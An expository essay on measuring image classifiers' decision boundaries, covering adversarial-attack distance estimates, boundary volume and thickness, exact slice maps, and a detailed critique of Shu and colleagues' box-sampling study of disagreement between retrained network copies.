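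DeepFool's result is more trustworthy than the single-step estimate, which can be too long or too short, because an altered image with a different label proves that the boundary is no farther away than that image. But DeepFool is greedy. It always moves towards the boundary that appears nearest from its current position, so it is not guaranteed to find the closest point. On a LeNet trained on MNIST, its changes averaged 20% of the length of the image, compared with 25% for the Szegedy attack and 100% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while the Szegedy attack took more than four seconds.

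Some attacks give poor upper limits on the distance to the boundary because they aren't designed to find the nearest boundary point. A common kind searches for the most convincing wrong answer within a fixed radius, so it tends to use the whole radius. For one image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that an attack with a radius of 0.5 ended 0.494 from the original, although the nearest tie they could find was at 0.178. The straight line from the original to the altered image crossed the boundary long before its end, so searching back along it would have given a much better estimate.

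In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared the distances found by attacks with the true distances from an exact solver, using more than 2,200 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they tried six attacks and simple random noise and kept the shortest change that worked. The resulting L-infinity distances averaged 4.1% above the true ones on MNIST and 2.2% above on CIFAR-10. The errors were regular enough that a straight-line correction would remove most of them. A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took eight hours on one desktop computer, while the whole original experiment, including the solver, used about 45,000 core-hours.

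These results are encouraging, but the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones classified at most 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The comparison also leaves out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not determine the exact distance, which may be the harder ones. Larger networks are difficult to check in the same way. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether any change within a given distance can flip a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

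Even an approximate distance gives some information about errors. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, applied DeepFool throughout training on three image datasets. Misclassified images were significantly closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones. But the average distance for all images shrank as training continued, even while test error was still falling. A cut-off δ chosen for one network may therefore flag far too many or too few inputs in another trained for longer.

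### The volume of the strip

Once an attack can test whether an input lies within δ of the boundary, random sampling can estimate what fraction of the input space does. Sampling is necessary because a grid with 100 points per pixel would need 100^784 points for digit images. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) draw random points, attack each one with a small fixed budget and count how many change label. The fraction that changes estimates the volume of the strip within δ of the boundary. When the strip is thin, dividing this volume by the strip's width gives the approximate area of the boundary.

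For the threshold classifier with a boundary at 0.5, 2% of the numbers between 0 and 1 lie within 0.01 of the boundary. Dividing this fraction, 0.02, by the width of the strip around the boundary, also 0.02, gives 1, the number of boundary points. A classifier that switched labels at three well-separated points would give 6% and a count of 3.

In high dimensions, the estimate depends on where the points are sampled. Burfitt and colleagues propose sampling from the whole input space, the neighbourhood of the training data, or the neighbourhood of points near the boundary between training classes. In their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, a smaller boundary was associated with higher accuracy. This pattern was less stable in fully connected networks.

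A label change proves that a point is inside the strip, but the attack can also fail on points inside it, so the estimated volume tends to be too low. Burfitt and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method. In networks that had trained long past their best test loss, many points far from the boundary had gradients that the computer rounded to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow. They advise using a different attack in those areas.

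### Boundary thickness

Distance measures how far an input is from a tie. Boundary thickness measures how gradually the probabilities change around one. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, take two inputs, x_r with the hard label i and x_s with the hard label j, and follow the straight segment between them:

x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s, with t from 0 to 1

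Along the segment they track g_ij(x) = p_i(x) − p_j(x), the difference between the softmax probabilities of the two classes. For two chosen levels α and β, the thickness is

Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ × ∫₀¹ 1{α < g_ij(x(t)) < β} dt ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the share of the segment on which the difference lies between the levels. Multiplying that share by the segment's length gives a distance, and E averages this distance over many pairs of inputs. If two inputs are 0.8 apart and the difference lies between the levels on a quarter of the segment, that pair contributes 0.2.

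When a classifier has a flat boundary and the segments run straight across it, thickness reduces to familiar widths. In the threshold example, the sigmoid with a slope of 100 has a thickness of 0.044 between the levels −0.8 and 0.8, which is the width of its output band. For a support vector machine, setting the levels to match the two margins gives 2/‖w‖, the width of the strip between them.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues used α = 0 and β = 0.75, so they counted only the part of the segment on x_r's side of the boundary. They drew 320 random images and created a partner for each by attacking the image towards a random wrong class, with an L2 budget of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, had thicker boundaries than networks trained without it. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, gave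 the thickest boundaries. Accuracy on images with blur, noise, bad weather and other corruptions followed the same order.

Thickness depends on more than the boundary's shape. Doubling every logit leaves every hard label unchanged, but in the threshold example it halves the thickness. Longer training can also thin the boundary, just as it narrows the output band. Yang and colleagues saw thickness drop each time they lowered the learning rate. The choice of pairs matters too, because a segment too short to reach both levels misses part of the band, and one that crosses the boundary at a slant makes the band look wider. The final number is an average for the whole network, so it doesn't identify which inputs are doubtful.

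### An exact map of a slice

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) draws the boundary exactly, without sampling, but only in two dimensions. It works for piecewise-linear networks, including those built from ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on (passing its value through) or off (giving zero). As long as no ReLU switches, the whole network is a linear formula, Ax + b, so any boundary inside that part of the input space is flat. The whole boundary is made of these flat pieces, joined where ReLUs switch.

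SplineCam starts with a polygon on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three images:

1. It draws the line along which each ReLU in the first layer switches, and finds every point where these lines meet each other or the edge of the polygon.
2. It traces the cells that the lines enclose, and works out the network's linear formula up to that layer in each cell.
3. It uses those formulas to draw the switching lines of the next layer inside each cell, which cuts the cells into smaller ones, and repeats this for every layer.
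4. In each final cell, it solves for the line where the two classes tie.

The output is a complete map of the boundary on the slice, exact up to rounding error. It also provides any number of boundary inputs to inspect. Humayun and colleagues took images from the border between "2" and "3" in a network trained on MNIST. Some of them clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the network's border was poorly placed.

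The work grows quickly with the number of lines, and even faster with the number of dimensions. In a plane, 1,000 lines can create at most 500,501 cells. In 784 dimensions, the flat surfaces of 1,000 first-layer ReLUs can create about 10^301 cells, before the second layer divides any of them. Humayun and colleagues used two dimensions to keep the computation tractable and the result easy to see. On a slice, they found 132,000 cells of a wide one-layer network in 134 seconds, but finding about 1,000 cells of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, took around seven minutes. For VGG16, they also replaced a step that takes the largest of several values with one that averages them, so the map is exact only for the modified network.

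A slice also shows only two of the 784 independent directions around a digit, and the shortest route to the boundary will rarely lie in that slice. An image can be in the middle of a large single-label area on the map and still be very close to a boundary in a direction the map does not show.

### Many directions at once

Paiton and colleagues look for the directions that a random slice would miss. Each of their successive searches starts from a correctly classified image x and looks for the change δ that minimises

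1/L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, which is high when the network gives that class a low probability. The first term therefore favours changes that fool the network, and the second favours short ones. A binary search sets the weight λ. The optimiser also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, make some wrong class win, and keep the new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

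After m searches, the changes span an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary is close along every axis. The boundary might still be far away in directions between the axes. To check, Paiton and colleagues draw 100 random directions inside the subspace by mixing the axes with weights from a normal distribution, which spreads the directions evenly. Along each direction, they run another binary search. They start with two points, one with the original label and one with a different label, then repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half whose ends have different labels. Ten halvings narrow an interval of length 2 to about 0.002.

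The output is a list of distances along the axes and a sample of distances between them, all of which are upper limits. If an early search misses the best direction, it also constrains the later searches, because they must stay at right angles to the direction it found. If the label changes several times along a direction, the binary search may not find the first crossing. The sample is also incomplete, because some directions leave the range of valid pixel values before they reach a boundary. Paiton and colleagues report distances only for the rest, which make up at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Leaving out the others probably makes the boundary look closer than it is in a typical direction.

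### A confidence score tested against distance

All these searches take time for every new input. A score that the network produces along with its label would be much faster, if it rose reliably near the boundary. Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping (HCM), which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, propose, is one attempt. The network has two outputs in place of the usual softmax: a direction d̂, with one number per class, and a magnitude R̂. In training, the target direction has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so its length is always 1. The uncertainty score is the amount by which the network misses that length:

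u(x) = R̂(x) × | ‖d̂(x)‖ − 1 |

With two classes and R̂ = 1, a confident output of (1, 0) has a length of 1 and scores 0, while an undecided output of (0.5, 0.5) has a length of 0.71 and scores 0.29.

Choi and colleagues tested the score on two moons, an artificial dataset of two-dimensional points forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a small network and marked every point with a score above 0.15. These points clustered near the decision boundary, where the crescents overlap. A plot of score against distance from the boundary showed high scores close to it and low scores farther away.

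The result is real but unsurprising. The marked points had directions along the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). On that line, with R̂ = 1, a score above 0.15 means that both coordinates lie between about 0.17 and 0.83, so the score is another form of output band and follows the network's own boundary. Two dimensions are also a very easy setting for this kind of score.

Choi and colleagues prove that a high score guarantees a large prediction error as long as the error in R̂ is relatively small. A low score does not guarantee a small prediction error, since a network that outputs (0, 1) for an input of the first class is completely wrong but has a score of 0. They also found that plain HCM on CIFAR-10 pushed its outputs too strongly towards single classes. It averaged 85.0% on a test of distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images, where chance is 50%. Adding mixup raised this to 89.4%,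 slightly below the 91.0% of a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data. HCM also needs its own output layer and training, so the score cannot be computed directly from an ordinary trained classifier, and a badly chosen learning rate or penalty can distort it.

### The boundary of another network

Better searches and scores would locate this network's boundary more accurately, but they would not show where another equally good network's boundary lies. In the threshold example, 0.45 is 0.05 away from a boundary at 0.50, yet the equally good threshold of 0.43 puts it on the other side. A strip of width δ = 0.02 would exclude 0.45, while one of width 0.1 would include it only because someone chose a larger δ.

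The linear estimate can be extended to two networks, and the formula shows what is missing. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* estimates the distance between their boundaries near an input as

|difference between the two networks' outputs| / ‖∇f‖

Suppose the first network has a logit gap of 2 between "1" and "7", with a gradient norm of 4, and a retrained copy has a gap of −0.4 at the same image. The outputs differ by 2.4, so the boundaries are about 2.4/4 = 0.6 apart. The image lies between them, so the networks label it differently. The first network is enough to compute the gap of 2 and the gradient norm, but finding the gap of −0.4 requires the copy.

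## Finding regions by attacking one network and testing its retrained copies

Shu and colleagues get the missing information by training the copies. They attack one copy, M1, to find points near an image where the label changes easily, then check how every other copy labels those points.

### Building a box from adversarial examples

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an image, an attack and a wrong class. Run the attack on M1, both targeted and untargeted, and keep the altered images to which M1 gives that wrong label. Collect at least 80 to 100 of them.
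2. For every pixel that the attack changed, record the lowest and highest value across these images.
3. Rank the pixels by the width of this interval, widest first.
4. Keep the b widest intervals, stopping when the remaining pixels are almost constant.
5. Draw 1,000 images from the box that these intervals form.
6. Label all 1,000 with every copy, and count the share that each copy gets wrong.

For attack k and wrong class t, the box is

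R_k(t) = [min₁, max₁] × [min₂, max₂] × … × [min_b, max_b]

where min₁ and max₁ are the limits of the widest interval, min₂ and max₂ those of the next widest, and so on. This shape is a hyper-rectangle, which is a rectangle with b dimensions instead of two.

Few attacks produce enough examples from one image. Shu and colleagues started from Foolbox, a library of 42 attacks, and ruled out most of them for this reason, including DeepFool and the Szegedy attack. They also dropped attacks that leave the image barely recognisable, such as heavy random noise. They kept the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and four others:

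- The Pointwise attack changes as few pixels as possible.
- NewtonFool follows the gradient that lowers the probability of the correct class.
- The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps and clips the pixel values after each one.
- The Moment Iterative attack adds momentum to steps of this kind, which helps the search escape poor solutions.

An example with four pixels, and three altered images instead of 80, shows how the box works:

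| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Altered image A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Altered image B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Altered image C | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Interval width | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | unchanged |

With b = 2, pixel 1 varies from 0.30 to 0.50 and pixel 2 from 0.60 to 0.70. Pixel 3 goes back to its original value of 0.50. Shu and colleagues do not say outright that leftover pixels keep their original values, but they imply it when they write that adding pixels to a box moves it away from the original image. The box therefore contains none of the three altered images that produced it.

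Suppose M1's label depends only on pixel 3 and is wrong whenever that pixel is above 0.53, while a second copy, M2, gives the wrong label whenever pixel 1 is above 0.35. M1 mislabels A, B and C, as intended, but labels every sample from the box correctly. If the samples are spread evenly across the box, M2 mislabels about 750 of the 1,000. With b = 3, pixel 3 varies from 0.54 to 0.56. This interval is narrow, but all of it is above 0.53, so M1 mislabels all 1,000 samples, while M2 still mislabels about 750.

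### Results for one digit

Shu and colleagues trained three sets of copies:

| Network | Data | Copies | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 10 | 1.2% to 3.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | 5 | 1.76% to 1.83% |
| MobileNet, a deeper network designed to save memory | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7.27% to 7.67% |

A multilayer perceptron is a fully connected network, with no convolutional layers. Most of the published results come from the LeNets and a single handwritten 1 from the test set. Shu and colleagues list six boxes for it in their 2022 paper:

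| Attack and wrong label | Pixels in the box | Samples M1 mislabelled | Samples the other nine copies mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, "2" | 375 | 91.5% | 0% for every copy |
| BIM with L-infinity, "7" | 380 | 78.2% | 0% for every copy |
| NewtonFool, "2" | 60 | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, "6" | 150 | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| Moment Iterative, "0" | 230 | 99.6% | 0% to 100% |
| Pointwise, "8" | 35 | 80.9% | 48% to 97.4% |

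In the FGSM box, the attack worked on M1 but did not transfer to any other copy. In the NewtonFool box, M1 labelled every sample correctly, but two other copies mislabelled all of them and a third mislabelled 99.1%.

By contrast, M1 mislabelled all of the original NewtonFool images, by design, and each of the other copies mislabelled between 62% and 100% of them. The attack had changed 403 pixels, but the box kept only 60 of those changes, so the other 343 pixels went back to their original values. M1's mistake depended on some of those 343 changes, like the change to pixel 3 in the small example. The samples are therefore new images that can be adversarial for some copies but not for M1.

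The 2021 paper reports 29 boxes around the same digit, including these six. In 18 of them, one copy mislabelled at most 1% of the samples while another mislabelled more than 75%. In seven of those 18, only M1 made any mistakes. The results in one of the Carlini and Wagner boxes nearly reverse those of the attack that produced it. The original images misled only M1, which labelled them "5" every time. In the box, which kept 175 of the 308 changed pixels, M1 mislabelled only 4.7% of the samples, but seven other copies mislabelled all of them.

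These differences are too large to be sampling error. With 1,000 draws, a measured rate of 91.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Zero mistakes in 1,000 draws means the true error rate in the box is probably below 0.3%.

### Results for the other networks

The multilayer perceptrons showed the same pattern on two more digits. Shu and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack to turn a 5 into a "6" and built a box from 230 pixels. M1 mislabelled 94% of the samples from this box, and the other four copies mislabelled none. With a 440-pixel box for a 7 labelled as "2", two copies mislabelled samples, M1 82% of them and M3 78%. M3 had mislabelled 28% of the original attack images, so sampling from the box made the attack transfer better to that copy.

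The MobileNet experiment used one photograph of an airplane, which a BIM attack altered so that it was classified as a deer. The attack changed nearly all of the photograph's 3,072 pixel values. Shu and colleagues enlarged the box in stages and tested all five copies at each stage. M1 mislabelled every sample once the box included about 200 values, while M5 never made a mistake. M2 and M4 made more mistakes as the box grew, then fewer as it took in less relevant values. At 2,000 values, the samples were still in an uncertainty region.

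The rise and fall for M2 and M4 matters because the procedure has no fixed rule for choosing b. For the digit 1, the narrowest interval in a box was 0.030 wide for NewtonFool but 0.0001 wide for one of the Carlini and Wagner boxes. A stricter cut-off leaves more pixels at their original values and can change which copies make mistakes. Shu and colleagues report that adding more pixels eventually moves the FGSM and Carlini and Wagner boxes to places where M1 mislabels nearly everything and the other copies mislabel almost nothing. A box's results therefore apply to one choice of pixels, and a slightly larger box from the same attack could give different results.

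### Uncertainty regions and transferable adversarial regions

Shu and colleagues sort the boxes by which copies make mistakes. A box belongs to an uncertainty region if one copy mislabels most of the samples while another labels them correctly. This definition covers the FGSM box, where M1 fails, and the NewtonFool box, where M1 succeeds and other copies fail. A box is a transferable adversarial region if every copy mislabels "a significant proportion" of the samples, as in the Pointwise box. The paper calls transferable regions type 3 in its results and type 2 in its discussion, so it is safer to refer to the types by name.

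Disagreement between copies can reveal that an input is in an uncertainty region, and Shu and colleagues propose using it as a warning. This method can miss inputs in a transferable region, because the copies may all make the same mistake.

However, the two categories overlap, because "a significant proportion" can be much less than all of the samples. In the Pointwise box, the gap between M3's 48% and M6's 97.4% means that at least 49% of the samples are also in an uncertainty region. The true share could be higher, since two copies can both be wrong about a sample and still give it different labels.

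The published rates don't prove that any one sample misled all ten copies. The shares that the ten copies labelled correctly add up to 162%, so each image could have been labelled correctly by at least one copy. It is much more likely that some images misled all ten, but only the labels for each image could confirm this. The 2021 results include better evidence from a BIM box with the wrong label "0", where each copy was right on at most 8% of the samples and the ten shares add up to 68.6%. If all ten copies labelled the same 1,000 images, at least 31.4% of those images misled every copy.

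Sorting images instead of boxes would remove the overlap. An image would belong to an uncertainty region if any two copies gave it different labels, and to a transferable region if all the copies gave it the same wrong label. Shu and colleagues had the labels needed to do this, but they published only each copy's total.

Nine of the 29 boxes are harder to interpret because all ten copies had nearly the same error rate, within 6.5 percentage points of each other. In one BIM box with the wrong label "2", the rates ran from 40.6% to 46.1%, although M1 had been the only copy to mislabel any of the original attack images. A single network's error rate would vary by about that much across ten separate batches of 1,000 samples. This similarity is surprising because the ten networks disagree sharply elsewhere, and Shu and colleagues do not explain it. These nine boxes make up most of the evidence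 for transferable regions, so someone should repeat the tests before relying on them.

### Whether only the seed differs

The LeNets' error rates on ordinary test digits raise a doubt about whether the copies differ only in their seeds:

| M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | M7 | M8 | M9 | M10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

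The error never rises from M2 to M10. If the seeds were independent and the copies appeared in random order, the chance of this would be about 1 in 60,000. Shu and colleagues may have sorted the copies by error after training, which would be harmless. But the pattern could also appear if each copy started from the previous one's weights or trained for longer, in which case the copies would differ in more than their seeds.

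In two of the 29 boxes, the later copies mislabelled far more samples than the earlier ones. In the NewtonFool box, M1 to M5, which have the highest error on ordinary digits, mislabelled at most 0.4% of the samples, while M6 to M10, which have the lowest error, mislabelled between 58% and 100%. In the Carlini and Wagner box with the wrong label "5", M1 to M3 mislabelled at most 13.5% and M4 to M10 mislabelled all of them. This pattern could be luck, but it is also what one would expect if longer training had moved the boundary in a consistent direction.

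The other two networks do not have this problem. The perceptrons' error rates differ by only 0.07 percentage points and follow no order, yet M1 mislabelled 94% of the samples in one box while the other four copies mislabelled none. The MobileNets also have similar ordinary accuracy but disagree sharply around the airplane. Retraining with a new seed therefore seems enough to create disagreement, though it is less clear how much of the LeNets' disagreement comes from the seed.

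### How far the boxes are from the original image

Disagreement is much more interesting in an image that still looks like a 1 than in one the attack has distorted beyond recognition. Shu and colleagues use a ball of L2 radius δ = 6 as the neighbourhood of the digit, and by their figures most of the boxes are too far away. Of the six boxes in the 2022 paper, only the NewtonFool box is entirely inside the ball, at an average distance of 5.3 from the original. The Pointwise box is partly inside, and the other four are outside, including FGSM, whose samples are about 14.3 away. Of all 29 boxes, six are entirely inside.

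Some of the distances are also impossible on the scale that the paper describes. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, no two MNIST images can be more than √784 = 28 apart, and no two CIFAR-10 images more than √3072 ≈ 55. The original Moment Iterative images with the label "0" have a reported average distance of 38.8, and the minimum in the same row (43.76) is larger than the maximum (43.30), so at least one of these numbers is wrong. For the airplane, the reported distances average 65.9 in the box and 256 for the original attack. The Pointwise box changes only 35 pixels, so no sample can be farther than √35 ≈ 5.9 from the original, but the reported average is 10.0.

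A second rescaling of the pixels could explain most of this. Image code often subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. This makes every distance about 3.2 times as long and raises the MNIST limit to about 91, above every distance reported for the digits. Replacing 35 black or white pixels with uniform draws between 0 and 1 would give a typical distance of 3.4 on the stated scale, or about 11 after rescaling, which fits the Pointwise box. The usual rescaling does not quite explain the largest distance reported for CIFAR-10, which is 288, more than five times the limit. Shu and colleagues do not mention a second rescaling, so this is only a guess.

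The scale changes what a radius of 6 means. On the stated scale, it is enough to erase a solid white stroke 18 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, which could be the entire digit. Paiton and colleagues found that steps of length 6 in the closest direction reduced even their adversarially trained MNIST network to 0% accuracy, so disagreement between copies at that distance would not be very surprising. If rescaling stretched the distances, a radius of 6 is actually about 1.8. That is slightly less than the length of 2 at which Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network failed on nearly every digit, and a person could still read most images that close to the original.

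The scale matters less when comparing sampled images with the original attack images, as long as both use the same one. The samples are usually changed less because the box leaves many pixels alone. Shu and colleagues count this as an advantage and describe sampling as a stronger attack, since one box supplies an enormous number of adversarial examples. Their view is fair for the airplane box, where M1 mislabelled every sample at about a quarter of the original distance. It's less fair for the NewtonFool box, because M1 mislabelled none of the samples, even though the average distance fell from 6.8 to 5.3.

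### What a box leaves out

A box lets each pixel vary independently, but attacks often change pixels together. Suppose an attack always makes two pixels add up to 1. Each pixel varies from 0 to 1 across the altered images, so the box is the whole square, including the corners where both pixels are black or both are white. If the network errs only when the sum is between 0.9 and 1.1, it mislabels just 19% of the box.

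The mismatch is far greater in many dimensions. If the adversarial images filled a 60-dimensional ball, they would take up less than one part in 10^35 of the smallest box around it, so samples from the box would almost never land in the ball. The mismatch is even more extreme for FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount. Images made with different step sizes therefore lie along a single line until some pixels reach black or white, whereas in a box around that line, hundreds of pixels can vary independently. M1 still mislabelled 91.5% of the FGSM samples, which suggests that its mistake extends well beyond the line.

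Independent draws also explore less of the box than 1,000 samples might suggest. Take a network whose score is linear inside the box, with the same weight and interval width for each of the b pixels. Moving all the pixels together from one end to the other changes the score by some total amount. When the pixels vary independently and evenly, their effects mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is only

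1/√(12b)

of that total. This is 3.7% for 60 pixels and 1.5% for 375. Nearly all the samples have a score close to the one at the centre of the box, so they usually fall on the same side of the boundary. This may be why so many of the measured rates are near 0% or 100%. It also means that 1,000 samples reveal the typical label in the box but very little about its edges and corners.

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, show that an average over a region can be misleading. They used an existing sampling method to find 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits, and a network mislabelled an average of 95.5% of the samples from them. They then tested the corner of each region closest to the original image, with sides one-tenth as long as the region's. The network mislabelled fewer than half of the samples in 14 of the 24 corners, including nine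 where it mislabelled none. The regions had three dimensions, so each corner filled 0.1% of its region's volume and would contain about one in 1,000 random samples. In a box that varies 375 pixels, the same corner would fill one part in 10^375 of the volume.

Dimitrov and colleagues propose a method that avoids the problem. It also begins with a box around attack samples, but then shrinks the box until a verifier can prove that every image inside gets the wrong label. The verifier is a program that bounds the network's output over the whole box, and when the proof fails, this bound shows where the box needs to shrink. An optimiser then trims each side separately, keeping the total width as large as possible. For changes in pixel brightness, the method worked for 193 of 194 starting boxes. On the largest network, the median box contained about 10^573 images and took around two minutes to find.

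The guarantee from Dimitrov and colleagues covers one network, but the idea could extend to retrained copies. If the verifier proved that one copy labels every image in a box "2" and another copy labels every image in the same box "1", the whole box would certainly be in a single uncertainty region. This would also show that the region is connected, which sampling cannot do. The main obstacle is network size, since the largest network they tested had about 62,000 neurons, and they say that current verifiers do not scale to ImageNet.

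### The number of images

The two papers give detailed results for only four images: a 1, a 5, a 7 and an airplane. Shu and colleagues write that they studied many other images with similar results, but do not report those results. Every box also comes from an attack on M1. For the LeNets, this is the copy with the second-highest error rate, so attacks on a more accurate copy might have found different places. All 29 boxes around the digit 1 share the same starting image and the same ten networks, so they are much weaker evidence than boxes around 29 different images would be.

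Other researchers have tested transfer between seeds on larger samples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) used 1,000 random test images and two copies of Inception v3, a large image classifier. The copies had different initial weights, and their training examples were in a different order. The paper measured the transfer rate, which is the fraction of adversarial examples misleading the first copy that also mislead the second. *TREND* (2020) trained ten networks from different seeds and found that the number of images that transferred varied very little between them. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, affected this number more.

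The findings of Shu and colleagues are compatible with a stable total number of misleading images across copies. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adversarial images mislead one copy and 300 mislead another. If they are the same 300, the copies may agree on all 1,000 labels, but if the two groups have no images in common, the copies disagree on at least 600. The four published images show that copies can disagree almost totally near an image, but four are too few to estimate how often this happens.

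## Thin cracks or thick regions

The boxes show that copies can disagree near an image, but each box covers only part of the region it lies in. Shu and colleagues picture these regions as small "cracks" with far fewer dimensions than the input space. On this view, a network's boundary runs around every image rather than mainly following the border between the 1s and the 7s.

Good evidence supports this picture. Attacks find wrong labels around a perfectly clear MNIST 1, and boxes with as few as 35 varying pixels contain many of them. This is surprising because the ten classes form fairly separate clusters when Shu and colleagues project 2,000 MNIST digits onto a plane, so one would expect a network to make mistakes only near the borders between classes. Random sampling from the full ball around a CIFAR-10 image finds no wrong labels, as it would if the regions containing them were extremely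 thin. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, saw a similar pattern in a controlled visual task where they knew the true border between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors stayed close to that border, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere.

### Two conjectures and a theorem

Cracks would also explain how a network can have a low error rate and still be so easy to fool. The generalization error is the probability that a classifier mislabels a new input from the same source as its training data. Shu and colleagues cite bounds on this error that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A hundred times as much data makes such a bound ten times smaller. Networks trained on millions of ImageNet photographs should benefit from this, yet they still have adversarial examples. Shu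 and colleagues offer two conjectures:

- Conjecture 1: all the uncertainty regions and transferable adversarial regions together have zero probability mass, so a new natural image has no chance of landing in one.
- Conjecture 2: the network's function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions, and perhaps inside some of them.

Their Theorem 1 supports the first conjecture. Let ℒ be a union of countably many regions in the cube [0,1]^d, each with fewer than d dimensions. If networks M1 and M2 give the same label everywhere outside ℒ, they have the same generalization error, however much they disagree inside it. A region with fewer than d dimensions has no volume, just as a line has no area, and countably many such regions still have none. A continuous distribution therefore gives ℒ probability zero, so disagreements there don't affect the average error.

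For example, suppose the threshold classifier from earlier keeps its threshold at 0.5 but reverses the label of every rational number. It would then make mistakes arbitrarily close to any input, but a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already suggested that adversarial examples might also be extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". If so, a lower test error would not be evidence that the cracks had closed.

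The theorem requires a distribution with a density over the whole cube, and handwritten digits don't have one. For example, a corner pixel is black in every training digit. The images in which that pixel is exactly 0 fill only 783 of the 784 dimensions, so they have no volume, but they include practically every digit. A classifier that mislabelled all of these images and nothing else would differ from a perfect classifier only on a set without volume, but it would be wrong nearly 100% of the time. For real images, zero volume does not imply zero probability, so Conjecture 1 needs separate evidence.

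### Every disagreement has some volume

Suppose copy A labels an image "1", with a lead of 2 over the next logit, and copy B labels it "7", with a lead of 1. The logits of an ordinary network are continuous, so a small enough change to the image cannot close either lead. If neither lead can shrink by more than 10 per unit of distance, A keeps its label for a distance of at least 0.2 and B for at least 0.1. The copies therefore disagree throughout a ball of radius 0.1 around the image, which extends in all 784 dimensions.

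The same argument works for any two networks with continuous logits, at any image where they disagree and neither has an exact tie. Every uncertainty region therefore has positive volume, except in the unusual case where it consists entirely of ties. The volume may still be tiny, since a ball of radius 0.1 fills only about one part in 10^1437 of the cube.

Continuity is a safe assumption here. Szegedy and colleagues show that a layer of ReLUs cannot stretch the difference between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. For the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, their upper limits on this factor multiply to about 790,000. A response surface could be extremely steep under that limit, but it could not jump. Continuity also rules out comparing the errors to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number. If an image gets the right label without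 a tie, so does every point in some ball around it, so the errors can be near the image but not arbitrarily near.

The low dimension that Shu and colleagues report comes from the pixels they held fixed in each box. A box with 60 varying pixels and 724 fixed ones has 60 dimensions and no volume, however the network classifies images. Even if a network labelled every image in the cube "1", a box of "1"s made this way would have only 60 dimensions. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the true regions may not be hyper-rectangles and that the dimension they find depends on the attack.

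### Labels jump but logits do not

Conjecture 2 is true of the hard labels of every classifier, so it does not describe anything specific to deep networks or adversarial examples. The threshold classifier's label jumps from negative to positive at 0.5, and a support vector machine's label jumps at its hyperplane. A region in which a network gives several different labels also has jumps inside it.

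Shu and colleagues point out that proofs of generalization bounds often assume Lipschitz continuity, meaning the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Hard labels break this condition, but logits can satisfy it, as the AlexNet calculation shows, and a proof can use the logits and the gaps between them. The jumps in the label are therefore no reason to think the bounds fail.

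A simpler explanation is that the bounds and the attacks concern different inputs. Generalization error is an average over images from the natural source, while an attacker chooses the images. A classifier can have a low average error and still mislabel some input near every natural image, without any discontinuity.

### Rare regions instead of null ones

Conjecture 1 has a testable consequence. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines algorithm decision boundary variability as the probability that two retrained copies give different labels to a random input from the data. If the uncertainty regions had zero probability mass, this variability would be exactly zero.

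The test errors of Shu and colleagues' own networks show that some natural images lie in uncertainty regions, by the definition they use. Two copies that agreed on every natural image would make the same number of mistakes on the same test set. But one MobileNet copy mislabelled 767 of the 10,000 test photographs and another mislabelled 727, so at least 40 photographs got the right label from one copy and a wrong label from the other. The same subtraction gives at least 230 test digits for the LeNets, whose copies may differ in more than their seeds, and at least seven for the perceptrons.

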